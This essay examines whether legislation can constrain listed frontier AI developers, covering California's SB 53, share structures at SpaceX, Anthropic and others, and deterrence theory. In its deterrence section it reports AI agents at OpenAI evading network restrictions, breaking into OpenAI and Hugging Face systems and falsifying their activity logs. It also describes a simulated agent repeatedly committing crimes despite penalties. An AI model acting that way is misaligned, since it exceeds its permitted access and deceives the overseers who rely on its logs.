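# Can Legislation Constrain Frontier AI Development by Listed Companies?

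## The argument and the kinds of law it relies on

Frontier AI development means training AI models that are at or near the highest capability of the time. A small number of companies, the frontier developers, do most of it, and most of them are publicly listed, belong to a listed company, or are preparing to list. Alphabet, which owns Google, and Meta have been listed for years. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, reported that Elon Musk's SpaceX pitched itself to investors as an AI-focused space company and that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, filed preliminary paperwork for a listing in June 2026. SpaceX went public that month. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, followed on 19 November with the largest initial public offering in history, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

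People disagree about whether legislation can restrain listed companies when their frontier AI development endangers others. One optimistic view is that such a company is easier to restrain than a single owner who means harm, because the law can reach its shareholders, directors, lenders, staff and assets.

### What a law could reach

In a training run, thousands of specialised chips adjust a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a statute written for frontier developers, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A chip that performed 10^15 operations a second would need about 3,200 years to do that many, and ten thousand such chips would need about four months. This threshold will become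 outdated as chips improve. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, changes to the bill removed the attorney general's power to adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. A state department now recommends changes each year instead.

A law might regulate training, including whether a developer starts a run and how large the run is. It might also regulate internal use, when a developer's own staff use a finished model before anyone outside has it. Internal use matters because developers use their models to build the next ones. ABC News' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026) cites a finding by the nonprofit Model Evaluation and Threat Research that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year before, largely because of help from AI. A rule that applied only at release, when outsiders get to use or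 copy the model, would not cover training or internal use. A law might also regulate security, because anyone who steals the weights has the model without the developer's restrictions.

California defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. These include a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon and a model evading its developer's control.

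Companies also make voluntary promises about these decisions. On the day of the listing, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would "pace the training and deployment of AI systems" for as long as safety required. A later chief executive could drop that promise but would have to obey a statute.

### Who decides inside a company

A company is a legal person. It owns property, signs contracts and answers lawsuits in its own name, separately from the people behind it.

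Shareholders supply money in return for shares. They elect the directors and vote on a few large matters, such as a merger, but they do not run the business. The directors form a board, which appoints and dismisses the chief executive, sets the broad strategy and approves the biggest commitments. Officers, meaning the chief executive and the other senior managers, run the company from day to day. So officers and their staff ordinarily decide whether to start a training run or release a model, though the board can overrule them. Shareholders who dislike the result can replace the board if they have the votes, but many do not. *Anthropic goes public* (Vonk, 2026) describes a structure with five classes of share in which investors provide money but do not make the decisions.

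Limited liability means that shareholders can lose no more than what they paid for their shares. Suppose a developer with $100 billion of assets and no insurance causes $300 billion of harm. The victims can collect at most $100 billion. The shares become worthless, but outside rare exceptions no court will make the shareholders pay the other $200 billion, so the victims bear that loss. Directors and officers are not liable for the company's debts either, though they are liable for their own wrongs.

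Listing leaves this arrangement in place and adds to it. The company must publish audited accounts and describe its risks, and its share price changes every trading day. Ownership can also spread widely. Revell (2026) reported in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* that Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the offered shares for retail investors, and in *Anthropic makes stock market debut* that index funds and workplace retirement plans could soon hold the stock too. The company also raises a great deal of money. According to Vonk, Anthropic kept about $78.8 billion from the offering, with another $26 billion from a private sale of shares alongside it.

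ABC News describes Anthropic as now facing shareholder pressure to profit from a technology that its own leaders call an existential threat. Some managers would rather wait to go public. In a statement quoted by O'Brien, OpenAI said it had not decided on timing because some things it wanted to do were "likely easier as a private company".

### Four bodies of law

Several kinds of law bear on a company like this, and they differ most in whom they protect and who can go to court.

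Corporate law governs relations among a company's shareholders, directors and officers. Anthropic, for example, is a public benefit corporation, so its board must weigh shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and against its stated purpose, which is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Shareholders sometimes have standing to enforce such duties, but a bystander whom the company injures generally does not.

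Securities regulation protects people who buy and sell shares, chiefly by requiring companies to tell them the truth. On 1 June, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had submitted a draft registration statement to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of securities markets. Anthropic could not sell shares to the public before the SEC completed its review, and the announcement itself had to follow a rule under the Securities Act of 1933.

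Liability for harm gives the injured person a claim. If a car's brakes fail because of a defect, the driver can sue the manufacturer, and a court can order it to pay damages. The claim arises after the harm, but the prospect of being sued gives the manufacturer a reason to test the brakes beforehand.

The remaining kind of law is a statute aimed at a particular danger, with duties that apply whether or not anyone has suffered a loss. California's act, for example, requires a large frontier developer to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The developer must also send the state summaries of its assessments of risk from internal use of its models, every three months unless it sets another reasonable schedule. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the civil penalty, which is up to $1 million per violation.

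As the California Legislature enacted it in 2025, that penalty applies only to large frontier developers, those whose revenue, combined with their affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous year. A private owner with enough chips and no sales would still count as a frontier developer and have to report serious incidents, but would not face the civil penalty for failing to report them.

### Four degrees of constraint

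Two laws on the same subject can differ greatly in how much they constrain a developer. A scale sorts them by what the developer must do.

- Inform. The developer must tell the public, a regulator or its own staff something, and may otherwise carry on. California requires a report within 15 days of discovering a critical safety incident, and within 24 hours where people face imminent death or serious injury. The purpose of such duties, as LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* describes it for the European version, is partly to close the gap between what frontier companies know and what governments know.
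- Pay. The developer may act but bears a cost, in damages, fines or taxes.
- Meet conditions. The developer may act only once it has satisfied some requirement. A drug company cannot sell a new medicine in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration approves it, and a licence to train or release a model would work in the same way.
- Stop. The developer may not act at all, because a statute forbids the act, a court has issued an injunction, or the authorities have seized the means.

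A law's grade depends on its remedy as well as its wording. A flat prohibition backed by a small fine works much like a price. For a company just over California's revenue threshold, the maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2% of a year's revenue.

Some cases are mixed. For example, a large developer in California must comply with its own published framework, so if the framework rules out release before certain tests, the developer faces something close to a condition. But the developer wrote that condition and can change it, provided that it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

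### The argument in five premises

The optimistic view, set out in full, runs as follows.

1. Frontier developers are companies answerable to many people.
2. Such companies, unlike a malicious owner, obey the law when breaking it is costly.
3. Existing law already supplies some duties and some prices.
4. Statutes can add the limits that existing law lacks.
5. Some legislature can pass those statutes and enforce them.

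From these it follows that legislation can constrain frontier AI development by listed companies.

In premise 2, a malicious owner is a person who has lasting control of a developer and either wants grave harm to others or accepts it as a consequence of pursuing other goals. The contrast depends on deterrence, which is restraint by the prospect of a penalty and works only on someone who would rather avoid the penalty. Against anyone else, the law must rely on incapacitation, which means taking away the chips, the money or the person's liberty.

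In premise 1, "answerable" means that other people can act against the company when they object to what it does. Directors can dismiss the chief executive, lenders can refuse to lend, and staff can leave and speak publicly. ABC News reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, left in September 2026 and wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Amodei replied with an essay that called for an industry-wide slowdown.

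The argument holds that a company is easier to restrain than a malicious owner. This comparison is easy to mistake for the conclusion, but it doesn't show that anyone can restrain a company enough. The conclusion also has four versions, one for each degree of constraint, and a reader could accept that legislation can make developers provide information and pay while doubting that it can make them stop. Some premises could fail without the others failing too. For example, if no legislature managed to pass anything new, the duties and prices in existing law would remain.

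Nolan, in *We Already Have Everything We Need to Regulate AI*, defends something close to the last three premises. The essay responds to a proposal by US senator Bernie Sanders that the federal government take half of the equity in the largest AI companies. Nolan considers this unnecessary because a government can command a company without owning shares in it. It can tax the company's profits or an outcome it wants less of, such as the automation of customer service jobs. Where a tax is not enough, it can forbid the conduct. Nolan adds labour unions as a check from inside the company, with workers' representatives on the board, as in Germany. The difficulty, in Nolan's view, is political, because "there are trillions of dollars on the side of doing nothing."

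### An early exchange about the large firms

Some years before the listings, participants in an online forum on AI risk informally debated much the same issues. They clearly stated both the optimistic case and two lasting objections to it.

The optimist gave serious policy work better than even odds of success, and was most hopeful about big companies. They had a lot to lose from breaking the law, and there were few enough of them to inspect easily. US arms-export rules already covered some software, which set a precedent. Many researchers would comply without much enforcement because they were wealthy and well regarded, and a ban would at least keep them from publishing. If a project cost more than $1 billion, perhaps fewer than 20 firms in the Western world could attempt one, and each would have reason to report a rival that cheated. The optimist thought overseeing these firms would be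 easier than the SEC's job of overseeing the whole financial sector.

A sceptic asked what the law would forbid, in terms specific enough to enact. An office that approved programs before anyone ran them would need staff able to tell dangerous code from harmless code, and the whole technology industry would fight it. An office of lawyers that looked for violations would mostly catch those committed in public. The sceptic's example was a self-driving-car developer who received a cease-and-desist letter because he uploaded videos of his work.

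Companies could also move. An American office would not by itself let anyone see what DeepMind, Google's laboratory in London, was doing, and if Canada declined to set up its own office, developers might go there. Similarly, California had funded stem cell research after the federal government restricted its own funding. The optimist doubted that other countries would hold out, because once most experts agreed on the danger, inviting developers to bring the risk with them would be unpopular anywhere.

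The two came closest to agreeing about computing power. The sceptic thought that requiring developers to go to a government office for permission above a set amount of computation had a better chance of working than a rule built on concepts. California later used a similar type of threshold to define which developers have duties, but did not require permission. The optimist conceded that the case for regulation depended on frontier systems staying expensive to build. If as many people could build one as can run a hedge fund, the optimist thought policy would probably not help, and regulation would not reach secret government projects in any case.

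The sceptic's other objection was about unintended harm. Murder and overthrowing the government are already illegal, but the sceptic was worried about someone who runs a program believing it will be fine and turns out to be wrong, and did not see how a law could prevent that mistake. The optimist replied that the real task was to stop the whole industry from drifting gradually towards unsafe systems, and that a government could coordinate this effort more easily than competing firms could.

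## Who holds the votes at the leading developers

Whether frontier developers are companies answerable to many people (Premise 1) depends a good deal on who has the votes to replace the board.

### How a listed company can still have one owner in charge

Ownership is dispersed when no person or small group has enough votes to choose the board alone. The managers of such a company need the support of outside shareholders. In 2021 Engine No. 1, an investment fund with about 0.02% of the shares in the oil company ExxonMobil, campaigned against the company's climate strategy. It won three of the twelve seats on the board because much larger funds voted with it.

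Super-voting shares, which carry more votes than ordinary shares of the same value, can make a campaign like that hopeless. If the public holds 100 shares with one vote each and the founder holds 20 shares with ten votes each, the founder owns a sixth of the company but has two-thirds of the votes. Everyone else could vote together and still lose. The company could sell another 99 ordinary shares, reducing the founder's stake to about 9%, and the founder would still have a majority of the votes.

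Nasdaq, where both Anthropic and SpaceX trade, considers a company controlled if one person, group or other company holds more than half of the votes for directors. It exempts controlled companies from certain governance rules, such as the requirement that most directors be independent.

Share structures of this kind used to be unusual. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41% of the companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of share, against about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. Among technology companies, 15 out of 31 did. Big investors have objected to these structures for years but have kept buying the shares. Technology companies that listed with two classes beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage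 points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. A founder who wants to keep control therefore has little reason to fear that investors will refuse to buy.

### SpaceX

SpaceX owns xAI, which develops the Grok models. SpaceX's Class A shares have one vote each and its Class B shares have ten, and Elon Musk holds nearly all of the Class B shares.

About 82% is a reasonable working figure for Musk's share of the votes at SpaceX, though reports from before the June listing differ. In April, The Next Web's *SpaceX's public IPO filing confirms Musk and insiders retain dominant voting control* (2026) put his share at roughly 79%, with about 42% of the equity. investingLive (2026) reported 85.1%, from the filing of 20 May. Fortune (2026) reported about 82.4%, from the amended filing of 3 June, and this is the best of the three figures because it describes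 the position after the offering. SpaceX filed its final prospectus on 12 June (orthogonal.info, *The SpaceX 424B Prospectus Is Free on SEC EDGAR*, 2026), but a late change in the number of shares on sale would have moved the figure only slightly.

On any of these figures, Musk can choose and replace the directors who would have to dismiss him as chief executive. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, an amended version of its registration statement, describes two separate sources of this control. Class B shareholders elect a majority of the board, and Musk decides that vote for as long as he holds most of the Class B votes. Both classes together elect the remaining directors, and he has a majority there too. He is also chief technology officer and chairman.

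He could also sell much of his stock without losing this power. Based on the May filing, Class B made up a little under half of all shares, so someone with just over half of Class B would own roughly a quarter of the company and still choose most of its directors. Before the listing, the Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds and other large shareholders, objected in a letter to the company, warning that buyers of Class A shares would have little or no voice in governance, even as their economic stake grew (CII, 2026).

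SpaceX poses a difficulty for premise 1 even if Musk means no harm. The optimistic view contrasts listed companies with companies under one person's lasting control, but SpaceX is both. If a person in that position turned out to be malicious, the other shareholders could sell their shares, or perhaps sue, but they could not vote that person out.

### Anthropic's five classes of share

Anthropic has divided control of the company between two bodies that need not agree. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, sets out five classes of share.

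- Class A is the stock that the public can buy. Each share has one vote and a claim on profits.
- Class N has the same claim on profits but no vote, except where the law requires one. Its holders are mainly business partners, and a share generally becomes Class A when one of them sells it to an unaffiliated buyer.
- Class E goes to employees other than the co-founders. It has no claim on profits and votes only on certain limited matters.
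- Class T belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company. It elects and removes a majority of the directors and does nothing else.
- Class F is a single share with no claim on profits. It belongs to a company that the seven co-founders own together, and it carries 50.1% of the vote on general matters.

Anthropic can issue any number of new shares without diluting the Class F vote. Lichtenberg points out that each founder would keep a say over the Class F vote even after giving away 98% of their shares. All seven have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, so they may eventually have the same votes with much less money at stake. The Class F share lapses only once fewer than three founders have been left in the founders' company for 90 days.

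The final prospectus kept this design. Zinner (2026), citing it in *Anthropic After the IPO*, reports that the general vote fills three of the seven board seats and the trust fills four, though one of the trust's seats needs a further approval. Zinner puts Amazon's stake at 14.6% and Google's at 13.4%, before counting some extra shares that diluted both slightly. Together the two companies own more than a quarter of Anthropic, but they have no part in the general vote because both stakes are in Class N.

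### One vote, worked through

Suppose a pension fund proposes a resolution asking Anthropic not to start any training run above a certain size until an outside reviewer has reported on the risks. Even if every Class A holder supports it, the founders can defeat it with their 50.1% of the vote against Class A's 49.9%. The registration statement warns buyers that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a stockholder vote.

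If three founders favour a resolution, three oppose it and one is undecided, they have no majority. The Class F votes then divide in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so if Class A splits 70 to 30 in favour, the resolution passes with 70% of all votes. Outside shareholders can therefore decide a resolution only when the founders are deadlocked.

Even then, the founders can still vote their Class A shares. Each owned about 240 million at the time of the October filing, or roughly 1.7 billion together. When the public offering closed, Anthropic (2026) announced that it came to 1.127 billion shares. If the founders all voted their Class A shares the same way, they would outvote everyone who bought in the offering, but in a deadlock they would probably be divided.

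Even if the pension fund won, its resolution would normally be only advice to the board under US law, because it concerns how to run the business. If the board ignored it, Class A shareholders could vote against at most three directors, since they have no vote on the other four.

Outside investors still have some protection because Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, gives each class of shares its own vote on any charter change that would weaken that class's rights. This keeps the founders from rewriting the terms on which outsiders invested, but it gives outsiders no influence over what the company trains or releases.

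### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

The trust is the strongest evidence for premise 1 at Anthropic, because it gives power over the board to people who do not profit from the company's growth. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic's 2023 announcement of the design, argues that directors feel pressure to put stockholders' money first because they answer only to stockholders. They feel this pressure even when the company's decisions could do serious harm to people who never dealt with it, and public benefit status alone doesn't remove it. Anthropic therefore created a new kind of stockholder whose legal purpose matches the company's public purpose. It expected this stockholder to care mostly about rare, extreme decisions, such as whether managers examine a future model for catastrophic risks or hurry to be first to market.

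If the trustees conclude that the chief executive is taking such a risk, they cannot cancel the training run themselves. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the registration statement expressly denies them any authority over daily management or strategy. They can, however, choose four directors who are willing to overrule or dismiss the chief executive, and the founders' 50.1% does not count in that election. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a Wall Street Journal article in German, describes the trust as able to stop company decisions, but the trust can do so only through the directors it chooses.

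The trust's power works only if the trustees use it promptly. In early October, the blog post *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) noted that one of the four board seats the trust fills had been empty since a director resigned in May. That left three directors on each side, so the trust had no majority, and under the charter of the time the chief executive broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest. That charter also required the company to notify the trust before certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, giving the trustees a chance to act through their directors.

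Much also depends on who the trustees are. They choose their own successors by majority vote, after giving notice to a committee of the board, and serve one-year terms that they can renew without limit. Zinner reports that four of the five positions were filled at the time of the final prospectus. The four trustees named in the October filing were Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health charity, Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Shah is the only one left from the original five, who included Paul Christiano, the founder of an AI alignment research group. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, judges that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. That seems fair, although Bernanke's experience as a central banker may make him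 better than most at telling a powerful industry to slow down.

By Mowshowitz's reading of the registration statement, the founders can also overrule the trust if the employees join them. The employees' Class E shares appear to exist partly for this purpose. In the original design, a large enough supermajority of stockholders generally could change the trust without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority would rise as the technology grew more powerful, as lawyers who helped design the trust explained in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). Those thresholds belong to earlier versions of the company.

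It is unclear whether a role for employees makes the trust weaker. Staff know more about the models than investors do, and some have left over safety, but most also own stock and many are loyal to the founders. In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board used its legal authority to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, but nearly all the staff threatened to leave and he was back within five days. A formal vote for employees may only formalize power they already have. If so, the trust is a real check on the founders when staff are divided or worried, but a weak one when staff support them.

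When enough founders leave, the Class F share will lapse and the Class A holders will elect three directors on their own. The trust will still elect four, and its share has no expiry date. Mowshowitz concludes that the trust will then run Anthropic.

### The other large developers

Meta is the closest to SpaceX in how its votes are held. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, holds about 60% of the votes through super-voting shares, according to the brokerage Webull, so no one can remove him against his will.

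Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who founded Google, hold most of a class of Alphabet shares that carry ten votes each. In recent years this has given the two of them slightly more than half of all votes. Neither has a majority alone, and neither is chief executive, so Alphabet's managers answer to the two founders together.

Microsoft and Amazon each have one class of ordinary shares, with one vote per share. In 2025 no shareholder had much more than a tenth of the votes at either company, including the big index-fund managers and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, so a shareholder campaign like Engine No. 1's could succeed at either.

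OpenAI is still private. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the operating company's directors and can remove them. It owned about a quarter of the equity after an October 2025 restructuring that OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. The attorneys general also supervise the foundation as a charity, which gives public authorities some influence over the body that controls the company. That influence may weaken. A critic of the structure told Fortune (2026) that if the structure made it difficult to list at a reasonable valuation, OpenAI might well ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement.

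The Chinese company Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models and trades in New York and Hong Kong, reaches a similar result without super-voting shares. A partnership of its senior managers has the right to nominate a majority of the board. If shareholders vote down a nominee, the partnership can appoint someone else until the next annual meeting. The structure is a little like Anthropic's trust, except that at Alibaba the managers choose the directors who oversee them.

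| Developer | Listed? | Who holds the votes | Who can choose most of the board | An "ordinary listed company"? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX (xAI) | Yes, June 2026 | Musk, about 82% | Musk | No |
| Meta | Yes | Zuckerberg, about 60% | Zuckerberg | No |
| Alphabet (Google) | Yes | Page and Brin, just over half together | Page and Brin, if they agree | No |
| Anthropic | Yes, November 2026 | Seven founders jointly, 50.1% of the general vote; Class A, 49.9% | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No |
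| Alibaba | Yes | Shareholders, one vote per share | A partnership of senior managers, by nomination | Only in part |
| Microsoft | Yes | Dispersed | Shareholders at large | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | Dispersed | Shareholders at large | Yes |
| OpenAI | No | The OpenAI Foundation, for directors | The OpenAI Foundation | No |

Only Microsoft and Amazon fit the phrase "listed companies" without qualification. Both train their own models, but the money and computing power they have supplied to OpenAI and Anthropic matter at least as much to frontier development.

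### Answering to people who have no vote

A developer that can ignore its shareholders may still need its suppliers. According to Zinner, Anthropic has roughly $900 billion of commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, and about $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026. It expected to keep about $117 billion from the offering and the concurrent private share sale. That is more than enough for the first year's payments but only a small part of the total, so Anthropic will have to keep earning or raising very large sums.

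Anthropic's suppliers have contractual rights beyond those that come with their shares. Google can still provide another $10 billion of financing, subject to conditions. AMD, a chipmaker, buys stock as its chips reach certain delivery milestones. Other terms cover what happens if Anthropic fails to pay its rent. Zinner adds that the existence of these rights doesn't show that any supplier has used them to pressure the company.

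If suppliers did use them, they would probably press for prompt payment and more orders. This is a general problem with premise 1, because most of the people a developer answers to want it to grow. A chip supplier has less reason than almost anyone to ask for smaller training runs. The trust is unusual because its members have no interest in growth, and OpenAI's foundation has a charitable purpose. No such body chooses the directors at SpaceX or Meta.

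Laws that give shareholders more information or more resolutions to vote on would therefore do little to restrain developers where a founder or a small group holds most of the votes. But a legal duty on the company itself binds SpaceX as much as Microsoft, whoever elects the board, provided that the person in charge would rather obey than pay the penalty.

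## Why a company is easier to deter than a malicious owner, and where that fails

Premise 2 holds that companies, unlike a malicious owner, obey the law when breaking it is costly. This contrast conflates how many people control a developer with what those people want, but the two vary separately.

One person can have complete control and mean well. Yvon Chouinard and his family owned the clothing company Patagonia outright, and in 2022 they gave it away so that its profits would go to environmental causes. Shoko Asahara had similar control over the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, which ran businesses and a chemical plant, and in 1995 he had his followers release sarin gas on the Tokyo subway. Dispersed control usually goes with ordinary commercial motives, as at Microsoft, but it doesn't guarantee them. The German chemical company IG Farben had many shareholders, and during the Second World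 War its managers built a factory at Auschwitz and ran it with prisoners, thousands of whom died. The managers accepted those deaths as a consequence of production, and the state approved, so no single owner had to want them.

Whether a threatened penalty will work depends largely on what the company or its owner intends. Concentrated control matters most when the threat fails, because few people can obstruct an owner who needs only a few people's cooperation.

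### When a penalty works

The economic theory of deterrence treats an offender as someone making an ordinary choice. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that a person commits an offence if it promises more than other uses of the same time and resources. On this view criminals differ from other people in their costs and benefits, and need not differ in their basic motives. If p is the chance of a penalty, s is its size and g is the gain from breaking the rule, the person obeys when

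p × s > g.

Suppose a law requires four months of outside testing before a developer's staff may use a new model, and skipping the tests would be worth $3 billion to the developer. The developer expects a 50% chance that the government will find out and an $8 billion penalty if it does. The expected penalty is $4 billion, so the developer runs the tests. If the chance of discovery falls to 30%, the expected penalty falls to $2.4 billion and the developer skips them. Deterring it would then take a penalty above $10 billion, or above $30 billion if the chance of discovery were only 10%. A single fine at California's maximum of $1 million would leave the developer with almost all of the $3 billion gain.

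If the same developer belonged to an owner who wanted the model to kill a great many people and did not care about money, the $8 billion fine would take away nothing the owner valued. Then s would be zero, and so would p × s, even if discovery were certain. Prison or the threat of death would raise s for most people, but not for someone indifferent to their own survival. Shavell (2014), in *A Simple Model of Optimal Deterrence and Incapacitation*, calls a person undeterrable when the gain from the crime outweighs even a guaranteed life sentence.

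Many malicious owners would not meet that definition. Someone who wants power, and will accept other people's deaths to get it, still has a company and a fortune to lose. People with good intentions can also be hard to deter. A founder who believes that humanity will survive only if the right company builds superintelligence first may think that outcome outweighs any fine or prison term. So premise 2 would be more accurate if it contrasted people who mind the available penalties with people who don't.

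The prospect of liability has little effect on a careless developer who is sure that a model is safe, because that developer expects never to pay damages. A fine for skipping a test still works, because it is due whether or not anything goes wrong.

### Stopping an owner whom no penalty moves

If an owner can't be deterred, the only option left is incapacitation. Shavell's model includes a test of when this is worthwhile. In his example, a crime does 100 units of harm and brings the offender 10, so preventing it saves 90. Locking the offender up for two periods costs 50, counting the prisoner's suffering as well as the state's expense, so prison is worthwhile. If the crime did only 40 units of harm, preventing it would save 30, which is less than the cost of prison. Seizing the data centres of a developer that might kill thousands of people would pass this test at almost any cost.

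Timing is a bigger problem than cost. In Shavell's model, the state can imprison people only after a first crime, so imprisoning them prevents a second. An owner who plans a single catastrophe has to be stopped before the first crime, so the government needs warning.

Even people inside the company may be warned late. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and evaluations got around network restrictions and broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) points out that engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May, but nobody understood its wider significance until an audit in July. A government watching from outside would probably take longer, particularly if the owner was hiding the evidence.

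The government also needs physical access. Large data centres are hard to hide because they fill big buildings and use as much electricity as a town, but police cannot enter one in another country without that country's help. Seizing the chips doesn't recover weights that the owner has already copied elsewhere.

Suppliers can sometimes act faster than police. A cloud company that rents out its chips can cut off a customer remotely. An owner who has bought the chips depends on fewer outsiders, though still on the electricity company. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) describes a technical version of the same power. Each of several countries would hold a cryptographic key and regularly send a signed message to the data centres, which would keep running only while enough messages arrived. With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, the data centres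 would halt if at least six countries stayed silent. Someone would have to install this system before the owner turned hostile.

### What makes a company responsive

Most companies depend on people who would make a breach more likely to be discovered or more expensive, which raises p or s in the condition above.

Staff can refuse to carry out an order, which delays the project, or report it to the authorities. Auditors may notice unexplained spending in the accounts. Lenders dislike breaches that endanger repayment, and loan agreements often let them demand their money back after a serious one. The company's assets are visible and hard to move, so a court can identify and freeze them.

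Insurers can help by charging careless companies more, but only if they can tell which companies are careless. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, concluded that compulsory insurance tends to make firms more careful when insurers can observe their precautions and less careful when they can't. An insurer could check whether a developer stores its weights on isolated machines, but would find it much harder to check whether the safety team took a worrying test result seriously.

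Listing adds to this pressure. Bostrom lists reasons AI developers had preferred to stay private, including disclosure, whistleblower rules, activist investors and greater exposure to regulators and lawsuits. These drawbacks for an owner are much of what the optimistic view relies on. He puts the direct cost of compliance at around $100 million a year for a company worth hundreds of billions, which is too little to matter much.

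US defence contractors show how far a government can control listed companies without owning them. Officials work inside the contractors' plants to monitor production, staff need security clearances, and the president can order a company to put government contracts first. Part of this control comes from the government being their main customer, so it would have less control over a developer that sells to millions of businesses and households.

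### Where deterrence fails for companies too

Limited liability leaves victims without full compensation when harm exceeds a company's assets, and it also gives the company less reason to prevent the harm. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of an electricity company with $100 million that might build a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses, because it can lose only the $100 million. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion considers a project with a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $100 billion, but the expected cost to the developer is at most $10 billion. If the project would earn $20 billion, shareholders would expect to gain from it even though the expected harm to others is five times that amount.

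Shavell found the problem less severe under a negligence rule, where a company that takes proper care owes nothing. Taking care then eliminates the company's liability rather than just making an accident less likely, so it can be worthwhile even for a company that couldn't pay for the harm in full. But this depends on courts knowing what proper care is, and even frontier AI developers disagree about that.

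After the most extreme catastrophe, nobody would be left to collect damages. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a mathematical model of a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), therefore considers collateral that developers would post in advance. Complete deterrence would require collateral worth twice the economic loss from a global catastrophe, probably more than any developer could provide. A smaller sum would still make developers somewhat more careful.

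There is good evidence that companies respond to these limits. A US Supreme Court decision gave some parent companies stronger protection from the cost of cleaning up their subsidiaries' pollution. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) compared the affected subsidiaries with others and found that their toxic emissions rose by 5% to 9%. The increase seems to have come from lower spending on pollution control, since production did not account for it. The companies adjusted to what they expected to pay, which supports premise 2 in one respect, but they did so by polluting more.

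Shavell (1985) explains in *Criminal Law and the Optimal Use of Nonmonetary Sanctions as a Deterrent* that when a fine large enough to deter would exceed a party's assets, the law can threaten something other than money. For a company, that can mean prison for its officers. This may be the best way to deter harms that exceed the firm's assets, provided prosecutors can show who made the decision.

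Companies can make that hard to show. A study in the *Strategic Management Journal* found that each additional layer of subsidiaries was associated with 39% more toxic emissions, according to the Strategic Management Society's *New study suggests major chemical corporations hide most polluting activities in subsidiaries*. This doesn't prove that layers cause pollution, because companies may place their dirtiest plants in the lowest layers. But that would also suggest that they expect the layers to protect the parent company.

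Within a company, the person who decides to break the law may not be the one who pays for it. Suppose a manager will receive a $50 million bonus if a model is released this year, and any fine for releasing it illegally will arrive five years later, after the manager has left. The manager would gain from the breach even though the company would lose. A standard result in economics says that how a regulator divides a penalty among the people responsible doesn't matter, because they can redistribute it among themselves. Pommey (2026) shows that this result fails when some of them cannot afford their share, so a regulator has to choose carefully whom to penalize.

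AI may also replace the staff who could refuse to cooperate. In 2023, the OpenAI staff's threat to leave worked because the company could not run without them. As AI systems take over more of the research, a similar threat will be less effective, whether staff make it for or against safety.

AI agents may not fear punishment as employees do. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) describes a simulated society of AI agents with penalties for crimes. In one study, an agent called Anchor received 54 of the 57 penalties and kept committing crimes, typically within an hour of game time after each penalty. Anchor had instructions to create conflict, and it treated a report against it as more conflict. One such agent tells us little about AI agents in general, but it suggests that an agent's instructions can affect its behavior more than penalties do. Penalties would still work on the people who own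 the agents and write their instructions, but there would be fewer of those people than there are employees today, and fewer witnesses. Agents might not make good witnesses, since some in the OpenAI incident falsified their own activity logs.

### Bostrom's two vetoes

Bostrom's paper defends a model for governing AGI development that he calls open global investment. In this model, one or more companies develop AGI under rules set by the host government, and people and governments around the world can buy the companies' shares. Bostrom describes this as "basically the status quo" and says he does not have a very high level of conviction in it.

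The most important feature for restraint is what he calls a dual veto, meaning that a project goes ahead only if both the company and the host government allow it. The company can decline to build a model it considers too dangerous, and the government can forbid a product or halt the development of more advanced models until the company meets certain standards. If the government ran the project itself, as it ran the Manhattan Project, there would be only one veto.

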